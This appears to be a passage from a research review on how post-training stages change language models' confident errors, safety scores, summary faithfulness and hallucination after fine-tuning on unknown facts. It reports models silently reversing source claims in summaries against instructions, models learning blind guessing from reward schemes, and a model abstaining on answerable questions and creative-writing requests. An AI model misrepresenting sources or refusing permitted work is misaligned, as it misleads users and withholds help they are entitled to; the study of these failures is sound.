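Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after post-training. They then followed Tülu 3 8B through its training stages, starting from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The last column of the table below is the number of confident errors divided by the number of confident answers.

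| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Confident and right (% of questions) | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 0.28 | 6.49 | 4% |
| SFT | 258 | 1.16 | 13.25 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 2.79 | 21.29 | 12% |
| RLVR | 852 | 3.83 | 24.62 | 13% |

The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, from one in 24 for the base model to one in seven for the final model. This is a fairer measure of how much less trustworthy confident answers became than the number of confident errors, which rose almost fourteenfold partly because the final model answers with high confidence about four times as often.

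The share of wrong answers also gives a simple test of calibration. If a model is at least 95% confident in each answer in a group, no more than 5% of them should be wrong. The base model passes this test and every later checkpoint fails it.

No single stage stands out as the cause of the increase in errors. SFT quadrupled the number of errors, while DPO added the most (363). The share of wrong answers rose by about 4 percentage points in both SFT and DPO, and by 2 in RLVR.

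The scores Lambert and colleagues published for the same checkpoints suggest that the later stages raised confidence without adding much knowledge. On PopQA, Tülu 3 8B answered 29.3% of questions correctly after SFT, 29.3% after DPO and 29.1% after RLVR. The comparison is loose because they used a different prompt, with 15 worked examples.

Confident errors on trivia rose by 37% after RLVR, even though the automatic checks in that stage covered mathematics and precise instructions, not trivia. It was unclear from the scoring argument whether habits learned on mathematics carry over to questions about people. In this case a change in confidence, at least, seems to have carried over. The increase isn't evidence that the model guessed more often, because the prompts asked for "only the entity name", which left little room to abstain at any stage.

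These errors are also hard to catch by asking the question again. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question with some randomness, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B gave the same wrong answer 68% of the time. The method in Kalai's lecture, asking twice and abstaining if the answers disagree, would miss most such errors. A related measure of agreement between samples ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one 78% of the time on base models, but only 51% of the time on instruction-tuned models, which is about chance.

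### Answer length and prompt format

In a second sequence from the same study, the SFT version of Mistral 7B gave far fewer confident answers than the base model, both wrong and right. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13, and confident right answers fell from 13.0% of questions to 0.4%. Zephyr, the version after DPO, made 655 confident errors.

This happened because the base model replied with a name of about three tokens, while the SFT version wrote sentences of roughly ten to twelve. If a three-token name has token probabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.98 and the answer counts as confident. If the model puts the same name in a sentence with seven ordinary words, each with a probability of 0.80 because other wordings would do as well, the mean falls to 0.85 and the answer no longer counts as confident, even though the name's tokens are as probable as before.

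Other measures support this explanation. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, the SFT version made 1,473 confident errors, 10% more than the base model's 1,341. Even at 0.95, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 6% to 14%, though the SFT version gave only about 90 confident answers at that threshold. SFT therefore probably didn't make this model more cautious. But the increase in errors at 0.80 is much smaller than the fourfold increase in Tülu 3.

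Length can't fully explain the results either, because Zephyr wrote the longest answers, around 30 to 40 tokens, and still had the most confident errors. By that stage the model must have given high probabilities even to ordinary words, so for long answers the measure partly reflects confidence about phrasing.

Huang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by measuring entropy only at the first token of each answer. Entropy is high when a model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates probability on a few. In the Mistral sequence, it fell from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reply in sentences often starts with a word like "The", and a model may assign that word a high probability even when its probabilities for the fact itself are spread out. The Tülu 3 sequence is better evidence because its answers averaged about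 three tokens at every stage. Its entropy fell from 3.63 in the base model to 2.82, 2.15 and 1.94.

The chat template is another possible cause of the extra confidence. To test this, Huang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, prompting the tuned versions with and without the template. The table gives the number of confident errors.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, chat template | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt |
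|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but the error counts don't clearly support that. Removing the template eliminated about half of the extra errors in Mistral, two thirds in Qwen3 and 85% in Llama 3. The weights look more important in ratios than in counts. Llama 3 made six times as many confident errors as its base model in plain text, and adding the template multiplied that number by six again. Both causes matter by either measure. The plain prompts didn't match exactly, because the base models also received an instruction and two worked examples.

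The template mattered much less in the MMLU study, where it added 3 points out of 16. The kind of question may explain the difference, because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter in either format, while the template can change the wording of the whole reply to an open question.

### Figures that disagree

*The Alignment Paradox* gives inconsistent counts of confident errors for the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The main results give 38, the separate results for the two question sets add up to 23, and the stage-by-stage comparison gives 63, though all three cover the same 22,267 questions. The final Tülu 3 model made 22, 37 or 14 times as many confident errors as its base model, depending on which count is used.

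The disagreement over accuracy is more serious. In the main results, post-training lowers accuracy in all five model pairs, and for Llama 3.1 8B it falls from 55.3% to 45.6%. In the separate results for each dataset, the accuracy of the same pair rises from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. These figures can't all be right, because the base model's overall accuracy has to lie between its scores on the two datasets, and 55.3% is higher than both.

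If accuracy fell by ten points, post-training made the model lose answers it used to give correctly, and some of those may have become confident errors. If accuracy rose, the extra confidence was partly justified. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the share of confident answers that are wrong is 11% in the main results and 6% in the separate ones. The lower figure is close to what one would expect from a calibrated model.

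Every version of the figures shows more confident errors and a larger share of wrong answers after post-training. The MMLU study found a change in the same direction using different questions and a different measure. The evidence that post-training increases confident errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many times they increase.

### Factuality and safety scores

Developers' own stage-by-stage scores cover more kinds of behaviour. Lambert and colleagues published them for three sizes of Tülu 3, but not for the base models. In the table below, TruthfulQA tests whether a model favours true answers over popular misconceptions, and the safety score averages six tests. Higher scores are better. The 405B model has no TruthfulQA score because the evaluation software didn't support the test at that size.

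| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| | TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| | Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | PopQA | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| | TruthfulQA | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| | Safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | PopQA | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| | Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO raised TruthfulQA scores by 9 to 12 points, but in the 8B model it also more than doubled the number of confident errors. These results are compatible because the tests cover different kinds of falsehood. Preference data can teach a model to reject a well-known myth, but they can't supply the birthplace of an obscure politician. A report that used only one of these tests could conclude that DPO makes a model more truthful or that it makes one less reliable, depending on the test.

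The safety score fell after DPO at all three model sizes, by 5 to 6 points in the smaller two and by 2 in the largest. The changes after RLVR were small and went in both directions, so they may be noise. Safety prompts made up about 15% of the DPO pool and 12% of the SFT prompts, so a lack of them doesn't seem to explain the fall after DPO. The method of choosing between answers may have contributed, since GPT-4o rated them on four qualities, none of which directly measures whether a reply could do harm.

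That is only a guess, because the average doesn't show which behaviour changed. A model can lose points by complying with more harmful requests or by refusing more harmless ones, and a developer would fix the two in opposite ways. Separate over-refusal and jailbreak scores for each checkpoint would show which one happened.

### Summaries that contradict their source

DPO also coincides with the largest change in a study of a different fault, unfaithful summarising. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose claims the models would reject as false or offensive. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of a report on a large scientific study. The documents in a pair differ only in the central claim, which agrees with the model's beliefs in one and conflicts with them in the other. Another language model judged whether each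 summary reported the claim as written. A summary with a clearly separate disclaimer still counted as faithful.

They measure the gap between how often a model faithfully summarises documents with agreeable claims and how often it does so for documents with conflicting claims. If it faithfully summarises 96% of the agreeable documents and 70% of the conflicting ones, the gap is 26 points. The table shows this gap after each training stage.

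| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Every checkpoint summarised at least 95% of the agreeable documents faithfully, so none had lost the ability to summarise. The type of failure on the other documents also changed. On safety-related topics, the 70B Tülu 3 model reversed the source's claim without any warning in 6% of summaries after SFT and in 47% after DPO. In a typical reversal, GPT-4o was given a document claiming that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, and was explicitly told not to correct the source. Its summary said the study had found evidence refuting the claim.

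Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination. A hallucinating model adds content that isn't in the source, while these models suppress or reverse content that is. The cause also appears to differ. A model usually invents a birthday because it hasn't learned the right one, but here it departs from the source because it has learned a firm position on the subject. On 306 pairs about contested political, historical and scientific questions, where the models had no such position, the gap stayed within 5 points of zero. A reversed summary still contains a false statement about the document, and someone who hasn't read the document can't detect it.

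The documents were designed to sound authoritative, which probably made reversals more common. Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation, and only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed the claim. When asked directly for a summary, the models still misrepresented 37–46% of the posts, mostly by softening the claim.

To find out whether safety training was responsible, the researchers ran the Tülu 3 recipe themselves on Llama 3.1 8B, once with all the data and once without the examples that a classifier had marked as safety-related. With all the data, the gap was 9.7 points after SFT, and DPO added another 12.1. Without the safety data, the gap was 8.7 points after SFT, and DPO added another 11.5. Safety data therefore explain very little of the overall gap.

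Even on safety-related documents, removing the safety training data reduced the gap after DPO only from 40.4 to 32.9 points. About four fifths of the gap remained, although Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on such topics. On documents with false facts or false mathematics, the gap grew from 20.8 to 25.0 points. Most of the gap must come from something else in the training recipe or from the base model.

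Crediting the first 8.7 points to SFT also assumes that the base model had no gap, which the experiment didn't test. Some indirect evidence comes from Olmo 3 7B. The researchers took a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries and calculated the probability each checkpoint assigned to them. On safety-related topics, the base model assigned higher probability to the faithful summaries more often than the final model did, and this preference was weakest after DPO. This method is useful for base models because it doesn't require them to follow instructions.

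In the same training runs, the version with all the data scored 88.2 on the Olmo 3 safety tests after SFT and 80.1 after DPO, so the decline in the released Tülu 3 models doesn't seem specific to one run. Without safety data, the scores were 49.6 and 48.4. DPO apparently weakened the refusals that SFT had taught, and had little to weaken when SFT had taught none. However, the run with all the data doesn't closely reproduce the original, since its average capability score fell by 3 points during DPO, while the overall average of the released 8B model rose by 4.

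### Objective, data and order

During the DPO stage of Tülu 3, overconfidence increased, safety scores fell and summaries became less faithful. This doesn't show that the DPO objective caused these changes, because the training data changed at that stage too.

The data for Olmo 3 differ a great deal between stages. According to figures reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the non-reasoning version had about 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not comply with, supplied 10,957 of the SFT examples and 2,203 of the DPO pairs, so its share of the data rose from 0.5% to 1.5% even though it supplied fewer examples. SFT also included 227,579 tool-use examples from a dataset that DPO didn't use at all. If refusals change between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, any of these differences could be the reason.

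Zahraei and colleagues changed the preference data but kept the objective. Starting from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, they ran DPO on 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a document with a conflicting claim. The gap on this test was 6.3 points for the SFT checkpoint and 10.7 after the new training, so it grew even though the pairs were chosen to reward faithfulness. The released DPO checkpoint had a gap of 21.6 points under the same prompt. The smaller gap after the new training suggests that the data matter, but it may partly reflect less training, since the original stage used hundreds of thousands of pairs. The researchers did not measure whether the new training reduced safety or capability, and they say their evidence can't separate the effect of DPO as a method from the effect of the preferences used.

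They also examined those preferences directly by giving the Tülu 3 reward model pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses. It scored the faithful response higher in 97% of pairs on contested questions and 79% on safety-related topics, but in only 23% of pairs where the source contradicted a known fact. The reward model therefore usually favours correcting a false claim over reporting it as written, which is sensible for answering questions but bad for summarising. Training on the same preferences with a different algorithm might produce the same behaviour.

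Because RLVR came after DPO, the 231 confident errors that appeared during RLVR show its effect on a model that DPO had already made more confident. RLVR might affect a base model differently. Each later checkpoint has also had more training. To check whether that alone raises confidence, one could continue SFT for as long as DPO lasted and compare the results.

Open models already exist that would allow a cleaner comparison for RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of 7B models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction-following and a mixture of tasks. They also removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning data and the pretraining data. Asking these models and their shared base the same factual questions would show whether RLVR increases confident errors without SFT or DPO before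 it, and whether the effect depends on the training task.

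## Experiments that fine-tune models on facts they do not know

Released checkpoints differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate a single cause by comparing them. Researchers can come closer to isolating one by fine-tuning copies of the same base model on datasets that differ mainly in how many of their facts the model already knows. If SFT on unknown facts teaches a model to make things up, as Schulman argued, copies trained on more unknown facts should give more false answers.

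### Sorting facts by what a model knows

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One question was about the capital of Toledo District, which is Punta Gorda.

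Before any training, the researchers tested whether the model knew each answer. They put each question in ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used these 170 answers to assign the question to a category.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
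|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not used | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

A fact in the Unknown category may still be stored in the network, since repeated failures to answer correctly can't rule that out. But in a later comparison, no fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. This means few of those questions can have been in the wrong category.

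Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 examples each, all with true answers, and varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all. They trained models for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data) and tested them on questions about other people and places, so the models could not learn any test answer from the training set.

These experiments count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the base model could answer the question before fine-tuning. They exclude wrong answers to questions the base model never knew, because every version of the model gets those wrong. The models in the main experiment never abstained, so whenever they lost the ability to answer a question correctly, they gave a false answer instead.

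### Why the harm comes late

Models trained on a larger share of Unknown facts had lower test accuracy, however long training lasted. But each Unknown fact took the place of a known one that might have helped, so the researchers deleted the Unknown facts and trained again on the rest to see whether they did harm themselves. The deletion made almost no difference when training stopped at the best score on a separate development set, after 5 to 10 epochs. After 50 epochs, the models trained with Unknown facts were clearly less accurate than those trained without them.

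The reason is that models learn unknown facts slowly. At the early stopping point they had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression over all their training runs:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set, and $U$ is the same figure for Unknown examples. Suppose half the training set is Unknown. If training stops when the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the Unknown half, then $K$ is 0.45, $U$ is 0.05 and the predicted accuracy is 39.8%. If training continues until the model has learned everything, both are 0.5 and the prediction falls to 36.4%. The measured accuracies for this dataset were 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The regression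 underestimates both accuracies, but its predicted fall of 3.4 points roughly matches the measured fall of 4.2 points.

Since $U$ rises during training, a regression can't fully separate the effect of learning unknown facts from the effect of long training. The runs without Unknown facts help separate the two, because they lasted just as long and lost very little accuracy.

Fine-tuning on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts still answered 98.4% of these questions correctly after 50 epochs. However, training on MaybeKnown facts gave the highest accuracy on the full test, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts. Developers who kept only the facts a model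 never gets wrong would therefore be filtering too strictly.

Replacing the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. In the half-unknown dataset, a model trained for 50 epochs on the true answers got 39 of every 100 test questions right and 61 wrong. With the replacement, it abstained on about 44, got about 34 right and got about 21 wrong, roughly a third as many wrong answers as before.

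Similar results have appeared in other models. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) found the same gap between training on known and unknown facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The gap widened as training went on and was smaller when fine-tuning started from an instruction-tuned version. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that LLaMA-7B did best after training on known facts, worse after a mixture and worst after unknown ones. False training answers did even more harm. Shuffling the answers among questions of the same type reduced accuracy from 29% to 11%.

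### Lost facts and interference

The 2024 study of LLaMA-7B presents its result as confirmation of Schulman's claim, but lower accuracy on known facts has more than one possible explanation. The model may have learned a habit of answering without using its knowledge, or storing the new facts may have damaged the old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

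They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell about 15 points, to 78%. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, finished 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts. These two models lost more, 18 to 19 points, on facts in the MaybeKnown category.

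If storing new facts causes a model to forget old ones, preventing the storage should prevent the forgetting. A transformer's layers contain attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which earlier research linked to stored facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention blocks of the small model, it learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at 93%. Training only the feed-forward blocks gave almost the same result as training the whole model. The remedy may not carry over to larger models. Kaplan and colleagues report in an appendix that training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting in the 7B and 8B models, and that they had to restrict training to a single part of it.

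When developers do want a model to learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one epoch, save a frozen copy, and then continue training on the full dataset with an added penalty. The penalty grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the frozen copy's. RLHF uses a similar penalty to keep a model near its starting point. With self-distillation, the small model learned 93% of the new facts, about as many as with ordinary SFT, and its accuracy on the held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak. With four methods that limited changes to the weights instead of the output, accuracy ended 10 to 13 points below the peak.

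Unlike most instruction-tuning data, these datasets consist entirely of short factual questions, and half of the facts are new to the model. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on held-out facts finished 7.4 points below the peak with ordinary SFT, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training.

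The loss from ordinary SFT looks large because it is measured from the highest score in any of the three runs, which the ordinary SFT run itself reached after its third epoch. Compared with the base model, ordinary SFT lost only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions. Five epochs of ordinary instruction data apparently did little net damage to facts this model knew well.

### The invented-name test

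The strongest evidence for interference comes from facts about invented places. Kaplan and colleagues gave some places names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave others random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country and trained the small model on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 of these facts. The question wording and training settings were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

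Fine-tuning on a million places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. Both kinds of name should have done similar harm if fine-tuning only taught the model to answer without knowledge, or if the model lacked the capacity to store more facts.

The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens in a name-like place name with tokens from random identifiers. The table below shows the results for 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity is the average cosine between the base model's last-layer representations of the invented places and those of real cities, measured before any fine-tuning. A cosine of 1 means two representations point in the same direction.

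| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 |

To explain this order, Kaplan and colleagues treat the network as an associative memory, which links a vector for each subject (its key, $k$) to a vector for its answer ($u$). One training step on a new fact, with answer $a$, then changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject by

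$$\Delta s_y(\text{old}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \,\cdot\, \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote dot products, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The first product measures how strongly the step favours the answer $y$, and it is the same for every old subject. The second measures how similar the new subject's key is to the old one's, so it determines which old facts the step disturbs.

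Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1.0. If Milan's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.7. If Italy was ahead by only 0.5 for Milan and its score doesn't change, the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, Greece's score would rise by only 0.1, and the model would still place Milan in Italy.

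This account predicts the order of the four rows but not the size of the losses, as its authors acknowledge. It also fits the measured similarities less well than the table suggests. Over many new facts, the predicted disturbance depends on the number of facts multiplied by their average squared overlap. If the similarities in the table are used as the overlap, that product is about 40 times larger for a million random identifiers than for 10,000 name-like places. Yet the loss was at most 4 points for the identifiers and 10.3 points for the places. Either last-layer similarity is a poor measure of the relevant overlap, or the equation leaves something out. One possible flaw in the equation is its assumption that keys stay fixed during training. The model's representations of real places moved about twice as far when it learned name-like places as when it learned random identifiers.

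Even without a complete theory, the invented-name test is good evidence that interference, rather than imitation, causes most of the loss of known facts in this setting. The test doesn't address whether imitation causes models to invent answers to questions they never knew how to answer, because the base model reliably answered every held-out question before training.

Finding no harm from random identifiers also doesn't rule out that the model learned to guess in some cases. It might have learned to guess only when a name looks like a random code, and questions about real cities would never trigger that habit.

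Self-distillation likewise addresses forgetting, not guessing in general. The frozen copy has learned to answer every question in its training data, so keeping the model close to it does not teach the model to abstain. A model could retain all its earlier knowledge and still make up a birthplace for a person who does not appear in its training data.

### Answers to unfamiliar questions

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on questions whose answers the base model never knew. When a model has no knowledge that links a training question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues hypothesize that the model learns this "blind guess" during fine-tuning and gives it whenever a new question is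 unfamiliar.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning one copy of Llama 2 7B on each of two sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over the four letters, while the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the right answer was A or D. This preference for B and C would be expected if the model were imitating the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data, and interference between similar subjects doesn't readily explain it.

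Kang and colleagues ran a similar test with trivia questions that had no options to choose from, using three sets of training answers.

| Training answers | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| True answers throughout | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | Mostly abstentions |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | A mixture of answers and abstentions, at about the same rate as on familiar questions |

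The third dataset is the important control because it contains the phrase exactly as often as the second. Adding abstentions to SFT data is therefore not enough. They have to be paired with the questions that this particular base model can't answer, which is the same condition as in the imitation argument.

These results show that unfamiliar training examples control what a model does when it lacks an answer. They don't show that SFT made the model invent more answers than the base model would have, because the experiment doesn't compare the two under the same conditions. A base model that sees a few example questions with answers will also usually supply an answer.

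The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues trained two models with a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model that also received −3 for abstaining guessed on unfamiliar questions, while the one that received 0 for abstaining learned to abstain. Both learned the response with the higher average reward, since a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Models can therefore learn to guess blindly from rewards as well as from imitating people.

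Reward models can learn to overrate unfamiliar claims. Researchers trained one reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, on text from GPT-3.5. The text contained many true claims that the reward model could not verify, and it learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. They trained another reward model on Llama 2's own text, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and it did not overrate them. After SFT, 47% of the factual claims in the biographies a model wrote were true. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 53% with the first reward model and to 64% with the second.

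A model can also learn to guess instead of using knowledge it has. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, proved for a simplified model that training on little-known facts can teach it to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. In their experiments with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, training on true but lesser-known facts lowered factual accuracy by 5–10%. Imitation could therefore also contribute to lost knowledge, and the invented-name test doesn't rule this out for real facts. Gekhman and colleagues also favoured learned behaviour as an explanation, because training on unknown facts of one type, such as where places are, lowered accuracy on unrelated types, such as who founded a company. That drop was less than half as large as the drop on the trained types, which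 interference between similar subjects might also explain.

### Removing unknown claims from training answers

Most of these experiments use answers of a few words, whereas real SFT data contain long answers that mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that training on new knowledge encourages hallucination, and they proposed an early remedy. For questions that require factual knowledge, they replaced the human-written training answers with answers from the base model itself, assuming these would stay within what it knows. This assumption can fail because base models also make things up.

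Becker, Kemmler and colleagues compared this remedy with several others in *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026). They call the general approach knowledge-aligned SFT, meaning SFT on answers whose facts the base model already knows. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base and about 3,500 questions and answers that volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project.

Their main method, Recall Rewrite, removes claims that the base model does not know from the training answers. GPT-5-mini splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim that depends on knowledge. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information" if too little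 is left. The method removed 21% of the claims that depended on knowledge and turned 302 answers into abstentions.

Recall Rewrite removes claims that the base model can't recall, whether or not they are true. For example, it removed the true claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model gave 27% all ten times, confusing this figure with dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

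Becker and colleagues tested the trained models on 500 biography requests and on WildHalu, a set of 500 requests about real people, places and things. About half of these subjects have no Wikipedia page. An automatic pipeline checked each claim against written evidence. In the table below, FActScore is the average share of supported claims per request, and it counts an abstention as fully supported. The paper calls abstentions "refusals".

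| Test | Training answers | Abstentions (of 500) | Supported claims | Supported share of claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| | Base model's own (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| | Low-confidence claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| | Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |
| WildHalu | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 74.4 |
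| | Base model's own (FLAME) | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 74.4 |
| | Low-confidence claims removed | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 79.4 |
| | Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 84.1 |

Recall Rewrite raised the FActScore on biographies by 42 points, but most of that gain came from abstaining. The 252 abstentions alone contribute about 50 of the model's 76.4 points. A fairer comparison uses the 248 people about whom both models wrote something. The ordinary model made an average of 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per person, and the Recall Rewrite model made 10.3 true and 8.0 false ones. The share of true claims rose from 49% to 56%, a real but much smaller improvement, while the number of true claims fell.

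The Recall Rewrite model mostly abstained where the ordinary model was inaccurate. The ordinary model wrote biographies for 248 of the 252 people about whom the Recall Rewrite model abstained, and in 224 of those biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in the Eurovision Song Contest. On WildHalu, the Recall Rewrite model more often abstained where the ordinary model was accurate. For example, it abstained when asked about the drug Lovenox, about which the ordinary model made 21 claims, all true.

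Some of this excess caution came from the rewriting step. Of the 302 training answers it turned into abstentions, 7 had lost no claims, and nearly a third contained computer code. The trained model declined 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing. A crude over-refusal test could count these as over-refusals.

The method that removed low-confidence claims comes from earlier work and uses the probabilities the base model gives to a claim's words. It raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36% to 45%, with almost no abstentions or loss of supported claims. Unknown claims in the training data therefore seem to cause some false statements apart from any effect on abstention. FLAME made no clear difference in this comparison, perhaps because its training answers included the base model's own errors.

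### Varying only the share of known claims

The methods in the table differ in many ways besides the share of unknown claims, so Becker and colleagues ran a narrower experiment. Every dataset had the same prompts, the same 302 abstentions and 1,777 other answers. The datasets differed only in which knowledge-dependent claims those other answers kept.

| Known share of the kept claims | Abstentions on 500 biographies | Supported claims | Supported share of claims |
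|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on 302 examples of abstaining, but only the first learned to abstain often. In its data, the answers contained facts that the model knew and the abstentions mostly went with facts that it didn't, so it could learn to abstain when it lacked the relevant knowledge. The answers in the other two datasets also contained facts that the model didn't know, which trained it to answer even without that knowledge. This agrees with the control by Kang and colleagues in which randomly placed abstentions failed to teach selective abstention. Interference doesn't predict the result, because forgetting facts would not make a model abstain less often.

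The results for 50% and 0% are almost the same, which doesn't fit the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found. But the two experiments measure different things: a model may steadily lose known facts as it learns unknown ones, while a rule such as "answer only when you know" may fail once the data contain enough exceptions. Three datasets are too few to settle this. The average answer also shrank from 16.5 claims in the first dataset to 12.6 in the last, so the share of known claims wasn't quite the only difference between the datasets.

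How a model handles missing knowledge depends on the number of abstentions in its training data as well as on the facts in the ordinary answers. When the researchers kept Recall Rewrite's usual filter but cut the abstention examples from 302 to 100, the model abstained on 66 biographies instead of 252, and the supported share of its claims fell from 56% to 44%.

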